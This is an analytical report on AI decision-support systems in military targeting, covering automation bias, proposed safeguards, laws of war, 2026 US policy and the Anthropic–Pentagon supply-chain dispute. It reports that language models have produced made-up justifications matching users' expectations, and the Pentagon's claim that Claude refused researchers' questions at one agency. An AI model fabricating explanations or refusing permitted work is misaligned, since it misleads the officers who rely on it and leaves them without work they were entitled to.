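The screen can also show a second explanation and the evidence that would decide between the two, such as "barracks or school; newest image not yet checked". Talbert wants doctrine to require this in some cases, although it slows the reader down. The second explanation can also become a formality. A staff that must present three plans can make two of them weak so that the general picks the third, and a program told to supply alternatives may also produce weak ones, even if nobody intends it.

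Keeping sources separate is easier. CSET's 2025 brief points out that one platform may flood the data from an area with reports from a single sensor, leading people and computers to rely too much on that sensor. A display that grouped reports by sensor would show, for example, that 40 reports came from one sensor. This applies the same principle as keeping satellite and radar warnings separate, and the software only has to preserve each report's origin.

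Explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to AI advice, but a written explanation is useful only to the extent that it reflects the actual reasons for the advice. CSET cites research in which language models made up justifications that fitted users' expectations, and other research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A link to the image or the intercept is safer than a paragraph from the model, because the user can check it. The user's training also matters. CSET thinks that a tool for summarising reports may suit a trained intelligence officer, but that nobody could responsibly give it to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot a missed indicator.

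### Training and deciding first

CSET recommends a course followed by practical experience for anyone who operates a decision aid, and an examination and a formal qualification for those involved in lethal decisions. It names the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's training programme as an early example. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, also recommend practical guidance and training in how to assess software's output critically. They point out that the word "support" implies that the software helps, when it may weaken the person's role. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes a course built around a fictional operation, Broken Signal, in which officers lead while an enemy disrupts and distorts their information.

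Giving each of the roughly 80,000 Maven users a single eight-hour day of training would take 640,000 hours, or a year's work for about 375 people. If the qualification were matched to each person's role, as CSET suggests, only those who select or approve targets would take the longer courses.

The West Point results are encouraging, and Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that they suggest training against automation bias "could be effective". The study did not test a course, so this is still a reasonable guess. A course's content probably matters more than its length. Analysts who have seen a detector fail at dusk know which labels to check, which they would not learn from a general warning to be careful.

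One procedural safeguard is to have analysts record what they see in an image before the software's label appears. If the two differ, somebody looks again. Doing this for every image would cancel most of the time the software saves. If each check takes a minute, checking one image in 20 would take 50 minutes per 1,000 images. The checks would also show whether analysts can still identify a vehicle without help, and how often they see one that the software has missed.

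The drawback is that people tend to defend an answer once they have given it, as some of the West Point cadets may have done. An army that adopted this method might therefore see less automation bias but more algorithm aversion. Having a third person settle the disagreements would help, because the analyst would not have to judge her own first answer.

### Arguing against the recommendation

A recent dissertation on military cyber intelligence tested three methods for reducing automation bias: adversarial questioning (challenging the AI's recommendation and looking for reasons it might be wrong), generating alternative scenarios, and using aids to reasoning about probability. The 156 participants used one of these methods or had no help. The experiment also varied the type of intelligence (intercepted signals, geographic imagery or open sources) and used two levels of ambiguity, making 24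 combinations.

Adversarial questioning worked best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the group without help, and by more in ambiguous cases. The overall gain was 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in how people think, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller one. If the four groups had 39 people each, sampling error alone means the gain could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 18 points.

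Whether questioning helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it makes people reject an extra 30% of wrong recommendations, but also an extra 5% of right ones. The change in the share of correct decisions is then

0.30 × 30 − 0.70 × 5 = +5.5 points if 30% of the advice is wrong

0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.3 points if 2% is wrong

If a system is very accurate, routinely questioning its output could lower the total number of correct decisions. Questioning might still be worthwhile for air strikes, because a wrong approval can destroy a school, while a wrong refusal may only delay an attack. It would mostly waste time when sorting supply requests.

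The dissertation also reports 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts alone detected 46% of the attacks, the AI alone 39%, and the two together 71%. If they had worked separately and missed attacks independently of each other, their combined detections would have covered 67%, so most of the benefit came from having two detectors that missed different attacks.

### Reviewers who start from different evidence

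All of the Minab reviewers started from the label "IRGC facility". One remedy is to give an imagery analyst the coordinates without the label and ask what is there. At 15 minutes per site, checking 1,000 sites takes 250 hours, which 25 analysts could finish in a ten-hour day. The analyst needs recent images, or she will describe the site as it was in 2013. In the dissertation's computer simulations, escalation depended more on how easily bias spread through the organisation than on how accurate the AI was. This result reflects the simulations' assumptions, but it supports using reviewers who have not seen each other's conclusions.

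Civilian-harm staff bring a different question and different evidence to the review. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and a thorough analysis of the risks before an attack. According to Straight Arrow News, about 200 people once worked on the mission, 30 of them at a central office. That is a small number for a military with more than a million people in uniform. The administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials gave Allam their informed opinion that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

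### A way to object

Somebody often has doubts, as one officer on the Vincennes did. A route for dissent would let any analyst put a hold on a target and would send the hold to an officer who is not responsible for filling the target list. If analysts put holds on 2% of 1,000 targets and each hold took half an hour to resolve, the holds would take ten hours in total.

The rule would achieve little if using it damaged careers. Hay argues that a commander who errs by following his own judgement may look reckless, while one who errs by following the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available. An army could weaken this incentive to follow the AI by asking after each error why nobody placed a hold, as well as why somebody approved the strike.

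Software may also make people less likely to speak up. Hay describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. These crews were pilots, but members of a targeting team may have as little reason to talk when they can all see the same high-confidence label.

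### Tempo, responsible-AI officers and incident reports

CSET argues that armies should match the speed and number of their decisions to the risks and to the quality of their decision-making process. It cites as a precedent the Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. The gun can fire by itself, but crews may switch on that mode only under strict conditions and by a well-known procedure.

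A limit on tempo could work in a similar way for targeting. Suppose that no reviewer may approve more than two targets an hour. Twenty-five reviewers could then approve 500 in a ten-hour day, and a list of 1,000 would take two days. To finish in one day, the commander would need 25 more reviewers. The commander would therefore know, before ordering a longer list, how much more time or staff it would require. The limit would not make reviewers think carefully, since an officer can spend half an hour on a target without asking a useful question.

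Most of CSET's other proposals concern the unit that uses the software. CSET wants commanders to set the time, place and circumstances in which a system may operate, to prepare their people to change its settings as conditions change, and to be able to withdraw it if its performance drops. Units would need regular certification, because a system that worked in one country may fail in the next, and they would log its use so that data scientists could assess its performance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the Pentagon should pay for data and evaluation teams at the major commands. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends that senior decision-makers take part in testing the systems they will rely on, which would let them see failures before a war.

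Commanders can withdraw a system only if people can still do the work without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may prompt leaders to cut too many people and too much time, leaving the force less able to cope when the software fails. If a team of 20 using the software has replaced 2,000 people, a commander who switches it off cannot quickly restore the lost staff.

CSET also proposes responsible-AI officers, modelled on the safety officers that many units already have. They would teach colleagues how the systems fail, pass on new research and write the first report when something goes wrong. Other units could search the reports in a central repository, and the Pentagon would publish some of them. When CSET wrote its 2025 brief, the Pentagon was still working out how to document such incidents.

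This would spread lessons faster than inquiries like the one into Minab. But people seldom notice when a warning has been left out, so incident reports cannot replace an audit of the discarded material. The officer's role may also become one more duty for a busy captain. CSET bases its case on the military's experience with safety programmes, but a forklift accident is much easier to notice than an omission from a summary.

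### Does checking give up the speed?

Armies buy these systems to act faster, and every check seems to take away some of that speed. The delay can also lead to deaths, because an enemy rocket launcher that escapes during a half-hour review may fire again that evening.

*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a related paradox. AI is valuable because it reduces people's mental work, but people also pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. The article cites an argument that AI can therefore be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Adding a check restores some of the work the software removed, and will feel most pointless to users of the most reliable systems.

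The usual reply is that armies can fit the checks to the stakes and the time available.

| Situation | Time to decide | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flying towards a ship | Seconds | Narrow criteria set in advance, automatic mode only on order |
| Rocket launcher that may move | Minutes | A second sensor, and one person who has not seen the label |
| Building on a prewar list | Days or more | Recent images, all linked databases, a civilian-harm review |

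Software can free up some of the time needed for these checks. American planners take 72 hours to prepare a day's air missions. One stage, matching aircraft and weapons to targets, takes 12 to 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut it to perhaps a few. If it took four hours, planners would gain at least eight. Ten reviewers could use four of those hours to check 80 targets, spending half an hour on each, and the missions would still leave earlier than before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect people to move from mechanical work to oversight and review. They also write that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the army also adapts who decides and who validates.

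I find one weakness in the reply that better software would not remove.

Whoever decides how much is at stake will normally rely on the target's record. Because of the error in its record, the Minab school would have counted as a military base with a low expected risk to civilians. It might therefore have received only a light check, when a full check could have found the error. The level of checking should depend on facts that are independent of how the target is labelled, such as the age of the newest image or the distance to the nearest homes.

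The time available is also partly a choice, as it was before the attack on Iran. If commanders may declare any target urgent, the light check will become routine, so an army needs to count how often they do this and ask why.

### Trials in military settings

Some safeguards have been tested much better than others. Explanations have the best evidence from soldiers, which comes from the Israeli experiments. The evidence for training is a comparison between cadets and civilians, and the evidence for adversarial questioning is the dissertation's experiment on cyber intelligence. The Australian Army Research Centre has also run experiments with Athena AI, a commercial decision-support tool. Warnings on old records were tested under the harsher conditions of a real war, and commanders overrode them.

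The case for mandatory expiry dates, discard audits, holds and limits on tempo is based on accidents and calculations. These can show that a measure might have worked, but not how staff would behave under it. Staff might renew records without checking them, or stop placing holds after a general complained.

Hay argues that nobody yet knows how far automation bias will affect Army units in combat. He wants the Army to study this at its combat training centres, where whole units fight realistic mock battles under conditions that he says civilian studies cannot reproduce. Researchers there could vary tiredness, stress and pace, and compare confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes.

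Such a trial could plant outdated records in the target lists of several headquarters and give the new procedure to only half of the headquarters. If staffs normally caught 50% of the planted records and the procedure raised that to 75%, researchers would need about 58 records in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. With ten planted in each exercise, each group would need at least six exercises, and probably more, because a staff that misses one old record is likely to miss others. The researchers should also record how many sound targets each group delayed and for how long, since commanders will want to know how much the procedure slows them down.

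## Law, government policy and suppliers' terms

Armies can choose whether to adopt such safeguards, but they already have duties under international humanitarian law (the laws of war) whenever they use software to plan an attack. The most detailed targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but lawyers generally regard its central targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state.

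### What a commander must establish before an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and a similar presumption protects places such as schools. Proportionality, the rule that Shereshevsky and Shany want to tighten, forbids attacks that can be expected to do excessive harm to civilians. Under the rule on precautions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

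The ICRC holds that people must make these determinations and remain responsible for them. They may use software to help, but the ICRC thinks an officer who relies on a single system's output is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all the available information. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports a conference session at which Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, said that a program can detect the shape of a tank or a man carrying a weapon, but that this is only a technical proxy for the legal question of whether a force may attack that tank or man now. The proxy can also be unlawful. If an army has been attacking men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area, a program trained on its records will learn an illegal rule.

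At the same session the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska asked whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. The law treats them differently. Suppose officers expect a strike on one man to kill five bystanders, and there is a 10% chance the man himself is a civilian. Counting him as a possible civilian death raises the expected total from 5 to 5.1, which would hardly affect a decision about proportionality. But under the rule of distinction, that 10% may determine whether they can attack him at all. The Protocol gives no percentage for "doubt", so whoever sets the threshold in a targeting program has to choose one. Britain has said that it applies the presumption of civilian status only where doubt is substantial.

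In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that Israel broke the law if it used Lavender knowing that about 10% of the listings were wrong, because it would have accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. This seems hasty as an argument about the rule of distinction, because human analysts also make mistakes at a rate their commanders could estimate, and few armies could fight if any known error rate made their targeting unlawful. Their argument about precautions is stronger, because a commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong also knows that checking matters, and must order more of it if practicable.

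### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander on the information available at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow his retreat, but the judges accepted that his belief was honest. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her".

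This standard is harder to apply when software has chosen the information. In an invented case, a brigade commander's screen shows a warehouse labelled "weapons store, 92%", with three images of soldiers unloading crates at dawn. The system holds 40 items about the building and displays the three that best match the label. One of the other 37 is a video, taken at noon two days earlier, of families queuing at the door for flour. The commander orders a strike for noon, and it kills some of them.

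Whether he acted reasonably depends on what "available" means. If it means only the three images, he did. If it means everything he could have opened, it matters whether he had time to look. Reviewing the 40 items at 30 seconds each would have taken 20 minutes, which is reasonable to expect before bombing a building that cannot move. But if he had 1,000 targets to approve, doing the same review for each would have taken 333 hours. If "available" means everything in the army's computers, hardly any commander could comply.

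Britain's declaration on ratifying the Protocol refers to "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time", which suggests that a commander must look beyond the first screen. But nothing prompted him to. If the display had read "37 more items, 4 inconsistent with this label", a court could fairly blame him for not opening them. Without that line, he has a good defence. The design of the display therefore affects what a court can expect of him, and commanders are easier to excuse when their army shows them less information.

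The duty of precaution also falls on those who plan an attack. Staff officers who set up a display for a specific campaign could reasonably count as planners, but an engineer who wrote its ranking rule a year earlier, with no particular attack in mind, probably could not. A state can also be responsible for a breach when no individual is guilty of a war crime, since the crime usually requires intent or knowledge. State responsibility matters for AI because the fault may be spread over many people who each knew only a little.

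Lack of time excuses skipping a check only in some circumstances. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time, as when a missile is approaching, from one that superiors create by demanding more targets. A check that is impossible in the first case may be feasible in the second. Davison asked whether humanitarian law sets a speed limit on decisions. It sets no numerical limit, but a commander who skipped a feasible check to meet a pace he had chosen would find that hard to defend. The ICRC cites 2016 US Army guidance that recognises slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

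Lawyers disagree about whether a state that strikes back after a false warning is justified in using force if it believed in good faith that it was under attack. Amoroso and colleagues point out that this debate has mostly concerned cyberattacks, although a mistake in nuclear warning would do far more damage.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase covers an AI-DSS.

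The argument against reviewing a decision aid as a weapon or method of warfare is that it doesn't injure anyone. Armies do not review maps or radios as weapons, and Klonowska herself distinguishes decision aids from systems that can use force. The argument in favour is that "method" refers to how a force fights, and a program that proposes targets may change this more than a new type of shell would. Dorsey and Bo (2025) support this side in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Drawing on reports about Israel, they argue that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that they have been left out of a debate dominated by autonomous weapons because they are seen as harmless aids.

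The broad reading fits the article's purpose better, since a state is supposed to find legal problems before it uses something in war. That reading needs a limit, because weather forecasts also influence which targets are bombed. A sensible version would cover programs that propose, rank or describe targets or estimate civilian harm, and exclude payroll and most logistics programs.

Even then, a review designed for hardware would be poorly suited to a program like Lavender. A lawyer can test whether a shell scatters fragments too widely, but such a program might be lawful if analysts examined each name for half an hour and unlawful if they took 20 seconds, so the reviewer has to examine the staffing and procedures as well as the code. The program also changes after approval. If developers retrain it every week, reviewing each version in full would take 52 reviews a year, but if nobody reviews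 the changes, the approval soon no longer covers the version in use. A workable compromise would be to approve a tested range of thresholds, data sources and uses, and to require a new review for anything outside it. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviews, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether a state had followed this approach.

### Instruments on human judgement

The best-known American policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It binds the Pentagon's own staff and covers only weapon systems. The 2023 text counts cueing and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so a ranking program inside a missile launcher falls under the directive, while the same program on a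 separate planning platform such as Maven seems to fall outside it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes that the directive does not cover the use of AI as such or set specific tests for it.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023, has a wider scope but less force. It explicitly covers decision support, and it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but endorsement creates no legal obligation.

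REAIM is a series of international conferences on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. More than 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the first, where Davison and Klonowska spoke. The conference documents cover military AI in general, including decision support, and call for appropriate human involvement. They are not binding, and support for them has fallen. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 meeting in Spain endorsed the text produced there. The United States and China both declined to endorse it.

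The UN talks in Geneva could produce binding law, but only on autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties agreed on a two-year mandate for experts to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

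The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all other autonomous weapons. For decision aids, it recommends measures, including technical standards, that would let users question an output, compare it with another source and take time to deliberate.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does it reach decision support? | Human judgement and automation bias |
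|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Inside the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | "Appropriate levels" of judgement, with training and displays that operators can understand |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes | Training to support informed judgement and reduce automation bias |
| REAIM documents | No | Yes | Appropriate human involvement |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided; no instrument yet | No | Non-binding principles from 2019, under which human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law |
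| ICRC proposals | No, though it seeks a treaty on weapons | Yes, in separate recommendations | Legal determinations by people, who must not merely "rubber stamp" an output |

The only text in the table that already binds anyone mostly leaves decision support out, while those that include it are voluntary.

### Changes in Washington in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that it also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements and ordered annual reviews of the directive. Gallego, a Democrat, warned that weaker safeguards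 and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

Yearly reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, though they can remove safeguards as easily as add them. Some parts of the directive do need revising. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine requires crews to use them that way.

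Congress has gone further towards covering decision support. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require new or revised guidelines for AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons among the uses the bill covers. That description fits Maven closely. But the bill would leave the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon.

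*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the Senate committee's version, which has more detailed requirements. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop the systems, that the systems record the data and logic used to select targets, and that the Pentagon keep a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. A related bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4682, would apply its duties to any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability", which would include decision aids.

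Of these provisions, record-keeping would probably help most. The Senate text's central phrase, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", would have changed little before the Minab strike, since people approved that target and were responsible for it. A record of which data supported the target, and how old it was, would have given a reviewer a basis for questioning that data. The systems also need testing, but the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do it.

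Neither version was law in November, when the House committee's chairman spoke about the unfinished negotiations (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). Democrats won both chambers that month. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee's text largely follows a bill he introduced with Chris Coons, so he could reintroduce anything the negotiators remove.

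### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit how an army uses its software. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) traces the best-known dispute to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on an internal platform called GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions.

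On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, the government announced that it would treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from defence contracts. It also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

The government's case rests on control and reliability. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, 2026). The Pentagon told the courts that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that people could die if it refused to cooperate during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government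 and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The company said in court that the government was punishing it for its views. Seventeen former national security officials later supported the company in a brief, which MeriTalk described in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards, and that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if they could be excluded for any that the Pentagon disliked.

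Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under a statute about risks from an "adversary", and also found that the government had retaliated unconstitutionally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". In September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader statute, which covers risks from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The majority attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term, not to the company's public statements. Steptoe's *D.C.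 Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The Pentagon's worry about refusals is reasonable for a system that officers depend on in combat. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. The worry is a better reason to buy another model, or to test Anthropic's thoroughly, than to bar contractors from the company's products. A refusal is also easier to notice than an omission, and an officer who gets no answer can ask someone else.

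Little of the dispute concerned decision support, and for the commander's judgement this is the most important fact about it. Both sides accepted that an officer could use Claude to summarise intelligence on a target or draft a report recommending the target, provided that a person then decided, and neither of Anthropic's exceptions prevented this.

Suppliers' terms are a weak substitute for law in other ways too. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. A company with no access to a classified network presumably can't check how officers use its model there either. The Pentagon replaced Claude with competitors' models within months. Memorandum 11 favours several vendors for each capability, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Having several will make it easier to drop the next supplier that objects.

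### A treaty or national rules

A treaty could bind armies that would never restrain themselves alone, and it would address the fear that a careful army will be slower than its enemy. But the most important states would have to join, and the mandate for the Geneva talks doesn't cover decision support. Amoroso and colleagues want a treaty that covers it, with national doctrine and military manuals as the fallback. Doctrine and manuals look much more likely than a treaty this decade, because the talks have dealt only with weapons for more than ten years.

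National rules are also easier to verify than a treaty. Treaty inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see a threshold in a settings file, and two armies may use identical software quite differently. A treaty that required "human control" would not help much. Klonowska criticises the phrase because it invites a yes-or-no answer, when a user's real influence may depend on whether she has one hour or five. A state is unlikely to show a rival the logs that would reveal how much influence users had, but it could show them to its own legislators, courts and inspectors if the law obliged the army to keep them.

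A government can change the national rules that restrain it. The president ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09 with one memorandum. A statute is harder to undo and would be binding, so the Senate's requirement for records seems more worth pursuing than another declaration about human judgement. It would apply only to one country's forces, but allies could extend it without waiting for agreement in Geneva by making such records a condition of sharing targets. An army that accepts a target from a partner needs to know how old the evidence is and who checked it, because its own commander will have to answer for the attack.
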